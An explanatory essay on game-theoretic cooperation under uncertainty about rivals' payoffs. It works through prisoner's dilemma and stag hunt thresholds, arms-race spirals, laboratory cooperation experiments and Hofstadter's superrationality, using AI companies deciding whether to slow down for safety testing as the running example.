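# Cooperation among competitors when rivals' willingness to cooperate cannot be verified

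## The problem and the games that describe it

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its oldest problems concerns competitors who would all gain if they all held back, but would each lose by holding back alone. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such problems in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and many researchers have since studied when these competitors should cooperate. Standard treatments assume that each player knows what the others want. Real competitors often don't know this, so a company may be willing to hold back but unable to tell whether its rivals are willing too.

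Suppose two companies are about to release similar products. Each would gladly spend another six months on safety tests if the other did the same, but neither wants to be still testing while the other takes the market. Each can say that it is willing to wait, but neither can see the other's intentions, and a company that meant to cheat would say the same thing.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) were in roughly this position in 2026. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), quotes Anthropic, a leading developer, as writing that a pause would require that "each can verify that the others have actually stopped". In September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a Saturday, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported. AP's *The problem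 with slowing down AI* points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but the proposals they have floated depend on others joining in. The endorsements revealed little about intentions, because a company that planned to race on regardless could have put out the same statement as one that would slow down if the others did.

### Two payoff tables

A company cooperates if it slows down to test, and defects if it releases at once. This gives each company four possible outcomes, and game theorists label their payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting while the other company cooperates. R, the reward, is the payoff when both cooperate. P, the punishment, is the payoff when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, is the payoff for cooperating while the other defects. In the tables below, higher numbers are better, and the payoff of the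 company choosing the row comes first.

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which T > R > P > S. Here T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker told about two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Similarly, if its rival cooperates, a company gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If its rival defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Two companies that follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

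In a stag hunt, the payoffs satisfy R > T, R > P and P > S. Here R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0.

| Stag hunt | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to chase a hare. Neither choice dominates, because cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and defecting is the better reply to a defector (2 rather than 0).

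A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection, because a company that switched to cooperating by itself would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. The stag hunt has two in which neither player randomises: mutual cooperation, where switching alone would lower a company's payoff from 4 to 3, and mutual defection, where it would lower it from 2 to 0. Both companies prefer the cooperative equilibrium, but that preference alone does not ensure that they reach it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, writes that the rational choice depends on what one thinks the other player will do, and that rational players need "a measure of trust" to hunt the stag.

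Suppose a company learns from a reliable source, before it chooses, that its rival will certainly cooperate. In the stag hunt, the company then cooperates too. In the prisoner's dilemma, it releases at once and takes the payoff of 4. Doubt about the rival is therefore the only obstacle to cooperation in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes, the argument for defecting in that game requires only that a player know its own payoffs. Better information about the rival does not weaken that argument. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has to come from something outside the payoff table, such as repeated play or a reason to expect that similar reasoners will choose alike.

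Some critics, including the economist Ken Binmore, conclude that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for problems of cooperation, because a problem has no solution if cooperating is not an equilibrium. That may be good advice about which problems to study, but it doesn't rule out competitors with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and a company that might be facing one has to allow for that.

### Types, priors and Bayesian equilibrium

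A company roughly knows its own payoffs but has to guess at its rival's. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, developed the now-standard way to model this. In one of his examples, two firms fight a price war without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. The price firm A should set depends on what A believes about B's costs. It also depends on what A thinks B believes about A's costs, because that belief will affect B's price, and then on what A thinks B thinks A believes about B's costs, and so on without end.

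Harsanyi cut this regress off by imagining a lottery before the game. The lottery gives each player a *type*, a bundle of private facts such as its costs, its resources and its information about the other side. Each player sees only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery, which are called the *prior*. If each firm has a one-in-four chance of having low costs, independent of the other firm's costs, then a firm that knows its own costs still believes there is a one-in-four chance that its rival's are low. Each player then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given its type and the prior.

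A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game. It assigns a plan to every type of every player so that no type can gain by changing its plan while the others keep theirs.

In an example based on the two tables, each company has stag-hunt payoffs with probability 0.9 and prisoner's-dilemma payoffs with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Each plans to cooperate if it has stag-hunt payoffs and defect if it has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. A company with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs will stick to this plan because defecting is its dominant strategy. A company with stag-hunt payoffs will too, because it expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 from cooperating and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 from defecting. The plan is therefore a Bayesian equilibrium. If the probability of stag-hunt payoffs is only 0.5, a company with those payoffs expects 2 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting,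 so the plan is no longer an equilibrium. The cooperation threshold lies between these two priors and has a simple formula. At the lower prior, two companies that both have stag-hunt payoffs will, without either making a mistake, both release early even though both would be happy to test.

Even the favourable prior does not guarantee cooperation. If every type plans to defect, a company with stag-hunt payoffs gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so universal defection is a Bayesian equilibrium at any prior. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) makes the same point about groups who share water and other local resources in *Heterogeneous situations with PD, AG, and CG players*, drawing on the economist David Kreps and his colleagues. Even when two players are certain of each other's stag-hunt payoffs, each will cooperate only if it expects the other to. A company therefore has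 to trust both that its rival has stag-hunt payoffs and that its rival expects it to cooperate.

For most of his paper, Harsanyi assumes that the players' beliefs all derive from a single distribution that everybody knows, though he later extends the theory to beliefs that are inconsistent with one another. In one of his interpretations of the lottery, each player is drawn at random from a population of possible players. No such population exists for AI developers, who are few and all unusual, so two companies could look at the same rival and defend quite different odds. A prior of 0.9 is therefore a judgement, and the equilibria that follow from it can be no more reliable than that judgement.

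### How a promise to cooperate can fail

A company's rival might say, "We will test for six months if you will." The company may not know the rival's payoffs, decision rule or actions, and any of these could cause the promise to fail.

The most obvious worry is about the rival's payoffs. Its investors may value being first more than anything joint testing could bring, which would give it the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. If a company with stag-hunt payoffs knows it faces such a rival, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as FAO shows for this pairing. The willing company defects because it knows the other will. Uncertainty about what a rival is *able* to do can also be treated as uncertainty about payoffs. In Harsanyi's framework, an option that is closed to a player is equivalent to one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. For example, Felstead (2026) warns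 in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent AI companies from pausing together. An outsider can't distinguish a company whose lawyers have ruled out joining a pause from one that doesn't want to join.

A player's *decision rule* is how it gets from payoffs and beliefs to a choice, and two players with identical payoffs may use different rules. Suppose the rival does have stag-hunt payoffs, but its board judges each option by its worst possible result, a rule known as maximin. The worst result of cooperating is 0 and the worst result of defecting is 2, so the board defects, however likely it thinks the other side is to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that maximin makes more sense in games where one side's gain is the other's loss than in a stag hunt, where a rational rival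 may be quite happy to see the other player do well, but cautious boards may still use it. Conversely, a rival with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs might cooperate because it takes its own choice as evidence of what a like-minded competitor will do. Philosophers disagree over whether that is rational. Harsanyi set the question aside by assuming that every player maximises its expected payoff. Without that assumption, a player's type has to include its decision rule as well as its payoffs.

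The company may be right about its rival's payoffs and decision rule and still be unable to see whether the tests are going on. Economists call this problem *hidden action* and distinguish it from *hidden type*, which covers both payoffs and decision rules. In a footnote, Harsanyi made nearly the same distinction between incomplete information, when players don't know a game's rules, including one another's payoffs, and imperfect information, when they don't know what moves have been made. His lottery turns the first into the second, since the rival's type becomes the result of a draw that the player did not see. This simplifies the mathematics, but in practice the two problems call for different evidence. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has proposed giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops inside AI companies, according to AP. Such evaluators could report what a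 company is doing this month, but they would have much less evidence of what it would do if a competitor stopped cooperating.

How much it helps to see a rival's action depends on the payoffs. Suppose one company moves first, and its rival can see the move and knows it can't be reversed. If both have stag-hunt payoffs, the second company will test if the first does, and the first, foreseeing this, tests. If both have prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, the second company would respond to tests with a release, because that gets it a payoff of 4, so the first doesn't test either. David Hume described this second case in the eighteenth century with two farmers who could help each other bring in the harvest but don't, and both lose their crops.

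In the mixed pair, a company with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs moves first and a company with stag-hunt payoffs follows. If the leader tests, the follower tests too and the leader gets 3. If the leader releases early, so does the follower, and the leader gets 1. The leader therefore tests, even though it is the one with a motive to cheat. FAO points out that both players would choose this order of moves if they could, because in the reverse order both defect. If the follower can't see the leader's move, a leader with the same payoffs releases early, because its move can no longer affect the follower's choice.

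### Which game is being played

The payoffs are therefore the first thing to establish. In a stag hunt, evidence that the others are willing to cooperate may be enough for a company to cooperate too, but in a prisoner's dilemma the company learns from the same evidence only that it could profit by cheating. Changing one payoff can turn one game into the other. If T in the first table falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, R exceeds T and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

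Writers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says it is, and reports a fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is about the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It agrees that the case for racing implies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But it argues that supporters of racing have the payoffs wrong, because the gains may be smaller than they look and racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that it is better described as a trust dilemma,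 another name for the stag hunt.

Which game applies depends on what a lone racer wins. If a reckless winner is likely to perish in the same catastrophe as everybody else, T drops below R and assurance could be enough. If the danger is modest, or the lead decisive, T stays above R. Nobody has measured this payoff, and the tables in these works record their authors' judgements. *Against racing to AGI* asks readers to rely only on the order of its numbers. The order is enough to identify the game, but a company that weighs probabilities also needs the sizes, as the example with 0.9 and 0.5 showed.

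Both camps leave out the possibility that a single round and the whole race are different games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has players choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. In each round, T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Unsafe play is dominant, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but two unsafe players also do better than two safe ones. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and it is not a dilemma because the players gain nothing from mutual restraint. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, as unsafe play builds up a private risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of escaping that risk, so mutual safety is better once the risk passes 9/68, or about 13 per cent. A manager who looks one quarter ahead and a manager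 who looks to the end of the race could therefore agree on every fact and still describe different games. Skyrms shows that an apparent prisoner's dilemma may also turn out to be a stag hunt once the players expect to meet again.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) left open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem at all, but observed that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. People designing remedies are therefore probably right to prepare for the prisoner's dilemma, the harder game. But a company choosing how to act today can do worse by assuming the same game. If two companies with stag-hunt payoffs each mistakenly believe the other has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, both defect and get 2, when each could have gotten 4 by cooperating. A company can also lose by cooperating because it wrongly believes its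 rival has stag-hunt payoffs. It then gets 0, when it would have gotten 2 by defecting.

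## How likely a rival's cooperation must be in a single encounter

For a company with stag-hunt payoffs, testing instead of releasing early gains 1 if the rival also tests and loses 2 if the rival doesn't. The company should therefore test only if it thinks the rival is more than twice as likely to cooperate as to defect.

### The cooperation threshold

To do the same calculation for any payoffs, let p be the probability that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is then worth pR + (1 − p)S, and defecting is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is the better choice when

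p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is the expected gain from matching a cooperator, and the right side is the expected loss from trusting a defector. Solving for p gives the cooperation threshold, p*:

p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

In the stag hunt table, P − S = 2 and R − T = 1, so p* = 2/3. This is why the company in the earlier example could cooperate when the probability of stag-hunt payoffs was 0.9 but not when it was 0.5.

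The threshold falls if cooperating alone becomes less harmful or defecting alone becomes less attractive. If a company that tested alone got 1 instead of 0, perhaps because some customers pay extra for a tested product, the threshold would drop to 1/2. If releasing alone was worth only 1 instead of 3, it would drop to 2/5. Two companies can have different thresholds. FAO describes a stag hunt in which one player has more to gain from joint cooperation and needs a probability of only 1/4, while the other needs 1/2. If both put the probability at 0.4, the first cooperates and the second doesn't, so the first gets the sucker's payoff even though neither wanted to exploit the other.

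p is the probability that the rival cooperates, not the probability that it has stag-hunt payoffs. A rival with those payoffs will still defect if it doubts that the company will cooperate. Suppose a company is 80 per cent sure that its rival has stag-hunt payoffs, and 80 per cent sure that a rival with those payoffs would trust it enough to cooperate. Then p is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is just below the threshold, even though both of the company's estimates are above it.

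In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p is high enough. T exceeds R, so the left side of the inequality is negative or zero, while the right side is positive or zero.

This argument uses the same p to value both choices, so it assumes that the rival's move is independent of the company's. If the rival were more likely to cooperate when the company did, the two choices would need different probabilities, and cooperating could be the better choice. Some philosophers think that similar reasoning on both sides is enough to link the two moves in this way. Letting the rival see the company's move before choosing its own is a less controversial way to link them.

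### When the rival moves second

Suppose the company has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs and moves first. Its rival might be a *reciprocator*, which answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, or it might be a committed defector. Let q be the probability that it is a reciprocator. If the company cooperates, it expects qR + (1 − q)S. If it defects, it gets P, because both kinds of rival reply by defecting. Cooperating therefore pays when

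q > (P − S) / (R − S)

With the payoffs in the first table, the formula gives a threshold of 1/3. A company should cooperate here if it thinks the chance that its rival will reciprocate is higher than that, even though it should never cooperate when the moves are simultaneous. With the stag-hunt payoffs, the threshold is 1/2, lower than the 2/3 needed in the simultaneous game, because a company that defects first can no longer hope to be the only one to release early.

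A rival may reciprocate because it has stag-hunt payoffs, or because it dislikes cheating somebody who has trusted it. In *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schneider and Shields (2022) measured how often people reciprocate. Their 150 students at a Californian university played prisoner's dilemmas for money, with T = 7, P = 2, S = 1 and several values of R. Each student played simultaneous games and sequential ones, moving first in some and choosing a reply to either opening move in others. Nobody learned the others' choices until the end. The second column of this table comes from the formula, and the others average the results for the two halves of the sample.

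| R | Share of reciprocators needed | Second movers who reciprocated | First movers who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 34% |
| 4 | 33% | 39% | 45% |
| 6 | 20% | 57% | 52% |

At R = 3, a third of first movers cooperated although they could expect to lose by it. At R = 6, nearly half defected although cooperating would have earned them 3.87 on average, against 2.20 for defecting. Defecting first was slightly more profitable than the formula assumes, because about 5 per cent of second movers cooperated even after a defection. When they are counted, the two choices were close at R = 4, where a first mover earned 2.16 by cooperating and 2.23 by defecting.

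The experiment also suggests how much defection comes from fear. At R = 6, 50 per cent of players cooperated when the moves were simultaneous, and 57 per cent did when they knew the other player had cooperated. If most defectors had been willing to cooperate but afraid of being cheated, certainty should have led more of them to cooperate. Most probably preferred to take the 7 by defecting.

### Rivals who want to be ahead

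The payoffs in the tables so far include only what a company gets for itself. Competitors often also care about their relative position, and a company whose investors compare it with its rival may count the rival's success as a loss. Suppose a company adds k times its rival's payoff to its own. If k is 0, it is indifferent to how the rival does, and if k is −0.2, it would give up as much as 0.2 points to lower its rival's payoff by one point.

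In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is then worth 4 + 4k to the company and mutual defection 2 + 2k. Releasing alone is still worth 3, because the rival gets 0, and testing alone is worth 3k, because the rival gets 3. Putting these values into the formula gives

p* = (2 − k) / (3 + 3k)

The threshold is 2/3 at k = 0, as before, and rises to 0.78 at k = −0.1 and about 0.92 at k = −0.2. It reaches 1 at k = −0.25, because the company then values mutual cooperation at 3, the same as releasing alone. If k falls any further, the company has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and won't cooperate even if it is certain its rival will. Modest goodwill lowers the threshold, to 1/2 at k = 0.2.

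A fairly mild preference for being ahead can therefore destroy a stag hunt. This preference is also hard to detect from outside. A company might be able to work out from public accounts what its rival would earn in each case, but k depends on what the rival's managers and investors want, and they have good reason to claim that k is zero. Even a company that doesn't care about being ahead has to allow for the possibility that its rival's k is −0.3.

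However, a single fixed weight is a simplification. Schneider and Shields also ran a game in which mutual cooperation paid one player 4 and the other 6. Among the players who would get the 4, cooperation was 24 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when both players would get 4, even though their own payoffs were the same in both games. They apparently minded that cooperation would leave them behind, so a competitor's k may depend on whether it expects to be ahead or behind if everyone cooperates.

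### Several rivals

Suppose the company has five rivals instead of one, and a single early release is enough to spoil the benefit of testing. The payoffs are those of the stag hunt table, with "the rival cooperates" replaced by "all five rivals cooperate", so the company now needs a probability of at least 2/3 that all five cooperate. If each rival cooperates independently with probability r, then r⁵ must be at least 2/3, so r must be at least about 0.92. A probability of 0.9 for each rival, which is well above the threshold with one rival, gives only a 0.59 probability that all five cooperate.

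This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If one early release doesn't eliminate the benefit of testing, the company needs only four of the five rivals to cooperate, and the required r falls from 0.92 to about 0.77. The result also assumes that rivals decide independently. If some common cause, such as a regulator's attitude, leads either all five to cooperate or none of them, a 2/3 probability that they all cooperate is enough.

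### How a small doubt can spread

So far, p has been a number that the company brings to the game. But the rival is making the same calculation about the company, and its answer determines what p should be. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that mutual suspicion of this kind could feed on itself. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out when it does so. Two countries decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons, and each gets these payoffs:

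| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −c | μ − c |
| **Hold back** | −d | 0 |

The cost of the weapons is c, the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival is d, and the gain from being the only one armed is μ. Arming corresponds to releasing early, and holding back corresponds to testing. Each country knows its own c, which is its type, but only the distribution from which its rival's c is independently drawn. F(x) is the probability that a country's cost is x or less. Every possible cost is below d, so any country would rather arm than be unarmed against an armed rival.

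A country whose cost is below μ is a committed defector, since it arms whatever its rival does. A country with a higher cost has stag-hunt payoffs, and the formula for p* gives it a cooperation threshold of (d − c)/(d − μ). Countries that find weapons expensive therefore need little assurance, and those that find them cheap need a lot. Put the other way round, a country arms if its cost is at or below a cut-off:

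cut-off = μ + (d − μ) × (probability that the rival arms)

Let μ = 0.05 and d = 1.25, and let costs be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then 5 per cent of countries are committed defectors, and the other 95 per cent like mutual restraint better than any other outcome.

The committed defectors arm, so each country faces at least a 5 per cent chance of an armed rival. That raises the cut-off to 0.05 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.11. Countries with costs between 0.05 and 0.11 now arm as a precaution, which makes the chance of an armed rival 11 per cent and raises the cut-off to 0.18. The cut-off then rises to 0.27, 0.37, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.82, and at the ninth step it passes 1, the highest possible cost. Every country then arms, including one with a cost of 0.9, which would have held back if it had seen even a 30 per cent chance that its rival would hold back too.

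Baliga and Sjöström prove that this is the only equilibrium whenever the distribution satisfies what they call the *multiplier condition*:

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c

Suppose a country with cost c expects every country with a lower cost to arm. Its chance of meeting one is F(c), so holding back has an expected loss of F(c)d. If that loss is at least c, arming is worthwhile even before counting any gain from being the only one armed. If this is true at every cost, arming keeps spreading to countries with higher costs until all of them arm. In the example, F(c) = c and d = 1.25, so the expected loss is 1.25c, which is never less than c. A smaller μ slows the spread but doesn't prevent it. Every country could hold back in equilibrium only if μ were exactly zero.

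Suppose that F(c) = c², which makes low costs rarer. The cut-off again starts at 0.05, but only 0.25% of countries have costs below that. The next cut-off is 0.05 + 1.2 × 0.0025 = 0.053, and it barely rises after that, so fewer than one in 300 countries arm.

The second distribution also has far fewer committed defectors, but the result holds when their share is the same. Under F(c) = c², 5 per cent of countries are committed defectors when μ is about 0.22. The cut-off then stops rising at about 0.35, and 12 per cent of countries arm, compared with all of them under the uniform distribution. The outcomes differ because the distributions put different numbers of countries just above the cut-off at each step. The more countries there are in that position, the more of them each round of precautionary arming frightens into arming next, and the arming stops spreading when there are too few.

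A model with only two types can't show any of this. In the earlier example, where companies had stag-hunt payoffs with probability 0.9, a company only had to check whether 0.9 was above its threshold, because there were no borderline companies that would race out of fear. A real competitor that estimates a 5 per cent chance that a rival is determined to race also needs to estimate the chance that the rival is nearly determined to race.

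More certainty about payoffs can also stop the climb. If 99 per cent of countries are known to have costs between 0.45 and 0.55, at most one per cent can have costs below 0.45, and the cut-off never gets near the main group. Information about one side may even be enough. Baliga and Sjöström show that the fear can't spread if one country's cost is public knowledge. With the uniform distribution and the numbers above, a country whose publicly known cost is at least 0.11 can hold back in equilibrium, and so can every rival that is not a committed defector. (They also show that costless messages can help, even when both costs are private.)

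Both examples leave out countries that would never arm. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add such countries to a later version of the game. Their weapons cost more than d, so holding back is their best choice whatever the rival does. Confidence then spreads from these committed cooperators to countries with lower costs, just as fear spreads from the committed defectors to countries with higher costs. If costs are uniform between 0 and 1.5 and the other numbers stay the same, both processes end at a cut-off of 0.25, so one country in six arms instead of all of them.

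There are two reasons not to read these figures as predictions. First, when every possible cost is below d, everybody arming is always an equilibrium, even when F(c) = c², just as universal defection was an equilibrium at any prior in the earlier example. Second, the calculation assumes that both countries know F, know that the other knows it, and follow the argument through nine steps. Decision makers who stopped after three would arm only if their costs were below 0.18. Jervis, a political scientist, had blamed such spirals on leaders who fail to understand them, but in this model the leaders who understand the spiral best are the ones who arm.

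### When both sides read the same evidence

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, a country can't infer anything about its rival's cost from its own. This assumption fits private matters such as a leader's ambitions or an investor's impatience, but it fits poorly when both sides face the same unknown fact. The danger of an untested product, for example, would be much the same for both companies, and each would have its own imperfect estimate of it. A company that estimates the danger to be high should therefore expect its rival's estimate to be high too.

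Games with this structure are called *global games*, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993. Each player sees the true payoffs with a small error, so the players' types are highly correlated. Baliga and Sjöström explain that a global game, like their own game, can have a single equilibrium, but for a different reason. The equilibrium in their game is unique because each player is very unsure of the other's type. Players in a global game have hardly any doubt about payoffs, but each remains unsure whether the other's estimate is slightly higher or lower than their own.

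A company whose estimate leaves it exactly undecided thinks its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it expects the rival to cooperate with a probability of about 1/2. As a result, companies cooperate when the cooperation threshold is below 1/2 and defect when it is above. Game theorists call the resulting choice *risk dominant*. With the payoffs in the stag hunt table, the threshold is 2/3, so both companies would defect, even if each was almost certain that the other had stag-hunt payoffs. If testing alone was worth 1.5 instead of 0, the threshold would be 1/3 and both would cooperate.

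The two models therefore suggest different remedies. If types are independent, competitors need to learn about one another. If types are correlated, competitors already know nearly everything about one another's payoffs, and changing those payoffs would help more, for instance by compensating a company that was left to test alone. Most real competitors have some doubts in common and others that are private. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Morris and Shin suggesting that a common element would not overturn their result, provided players' private circumstances still differ enough.

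### Evidence on how often people cooperate

These calculations require an estimate of how likely a rival is to cooperate, and the best-controlled evidence comes from laboratory games played for small sums, mostly by students. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), 348 students each made a single choice with an anonymous partner. The payoffs in dollars were T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, and R was 3, 4, 5 or 6 depending on the session. Cooperation rose with R, from 23 per cent at R = 3 to 34, 51 and 60 per cent at the higher values, although defecting paid more in every session. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three later experiments with 1,993 people, in which the most robust influence on cooperation was likewise how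 much more mutual cooperation paid than mutual defection.

After choosing, Charness and colleagues' students guessed what share of the others had cooperated. Only one of the 24 who guessed less than 10 per cent had cooperated, compared with about half of those who guessed between 50 and 60 per cent and all 12 who guessed 90 per cent or more. If the students had cared only about money, their expectations should not have affected their choices, because defecting in a prisoner's dilemma earns more however likely the other player is to cooperate. The pattern is what one would expect if many of them valued mutual cooperation above its cash value. The game would then have been a stag hunt for them, and each would have had a different threshold for how likely the other player's cooperation had to be.

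Simple kindness explains this cooperation less well, because people seem to place extra value mostly on the welfare of those who cooperate with them. The nineteenth-century economist Edgeworth proposed that people add some fraction of another's welfare to their own, which means a positive k. In this game, a student who cooperates with a defector loses $1 and gives the defector $5, so anyone with k above 1/5 should cooperate even with a defector. Yet when Schneider and Shields used similar payoffs, only about 5 per cent of second movers cooperated after a defection.

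Players' choices may also have influenced their guesses. Someone who has just cooperated may assume that others are similar, or may want to believe that the choice was sensible. With other things held equal, cooperators' guesses were about 26 points higher than defectors'. To avoid this problem, Charness and colleagues asked 199 people who had not played to guess the rates. They too expected more cooperation when R was higher, but they were too optimistic, especially where cooperation was rare. At R = 6 they guessed 63 per cent, and the true figure was 60. At R = 3 they guessed 46 per cent, twice the true figure of 23. Schneider and Shields's players also overestimated cooperation at R = 3, expecting about 52 per cent to cooperate when only 29 per cent did. If competitors share this bias, they will overestimate p most when the payoffs are least favourable to cooperation.

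These rates reflect both a player's type and its expectations, because a conditional cooperator who expects others to defect will defect too. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated the two. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so it cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group 1.6 in total. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. The table determined real payments for one randomly chosen member of each group, who could respond to the others' contributions without guessing them.

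Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent were committed defectors, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 per cent matched the others up to about half the tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. The 22 conditional cooperators mostly gave somewhat less than the others, and only four matched them exactly at every level.

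Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, pooled more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications. They confirmed that conditional cooperation is the most common pattern and that free riding is frequent, while people who give generously regardless of what others do are very rare. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) repeated the design of Fischbacher and colleagues in Russia and found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types. However, some of the people who appear to reciprocate may have misunderstood the game. When Ferraro and Vossler (2010) had people play against computers, so that nobody else could benefit from their contributions, about half still filled in their tables like conditional cooperators.

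If half of all rivals were reciprocators, a company with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs could safely cooperate first, because it needs only a 1/3 probability that its rival will reciprocate. The same share would be too low for two companies with stag-hunt payoffs moving simultaneously, because each needs a 2/3 probability that the other will cooperate.

The share of reciprocators changes with the payoffs. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had 138 Americans play eight prisoner's dilemmas in which the second mover could see the first move. In all eight games, 13 per cent were conditional cooperators and 13 per cent were free riders. The remaining 74 per cent changed their strategy at least once. They reciprocated less when cheating earned them more, and more when cheating would hurt the first mover badly. A rival that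 has kept its word over small matters may therefore defect when a whole market is at stake, so a company estimating p needs evidence from decisions with similar payoffs.

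## Cooperating because rivals reason alike

The cooperation threshold rests on the assumption that a company can infer nothing about its rival's choice from its own. That looks wrong if the two companies have the same payoffs and reason about them in the same way, because they will then probably make the same choice. Each might see itself as choosing between both companies testing and both releasing early, and it prefers that both test. Philosophers disagree over whether this is a good reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

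### Hofstadter's argument and his letter

The best-known version of the argument comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. All the players face the same payoffs, and each will decide by reasoning alone.
2. If reasoning settles the question, it settles it the same way for everybody, just as two children in different towns who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39.
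3. So either all the players will cooperate or all of them will defect.
4. Each player does better if all cooperate, so reasoning favours cooperation, and each cooperates.

Hofstadter thinks a player who moves from defecting to cooperating should revise its view of what the other players will do, and that this doesn't require a belief in telepathy. He compares the player to someone with a pile of sealed envelopes that hold other people's answers to the same division problem. If she corrects her own answer from 49 to 39, she changes her mind about which numbers are in the envelopes without thinking that the numbers themselves have changed.

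Hofstadter calls players who reason like this *superrational*. His definition is recursive, because a superrational player must be able to count on the others to be rational, to count on everyone else's rationality, and so on without end. The argument requires a symmetric game and the knowledge that everybody else in it is superrational, and competitors rarely have either. Hofstadter gave only examples of the idea. According to LessWrong, an online forum that discusses such arguments, he never published a full theory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later built the same intuition into what he called functional decision theory.

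In 1983 Hofstadter tried the argument on twenty friends. He asked each for a single letter, C or D, which he would play against each of the other nineteen in a prisoner's dilemma with T = $5, R = $3, P = $1 and S = $0. Each would get $57 if everybody cooperated and $19 if everybody defected, while a lone defector would get $95. He told them to maximise their own winnings and not to talk to anyone.

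Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several defectors gave the dominance argument. One of them, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep over the problem but couldn't dismiss the thought that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. The cooperators disappointed Hofstadter too, because those he quotes had cooperated for other reasons. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to list him as a defector.

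The experiment is a weak test of what superrational players would do. Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational all the recipients were, and twenty of his friends are an odd sample. But the experiment does show that a clever person can't assume other clever people will accept the argument.

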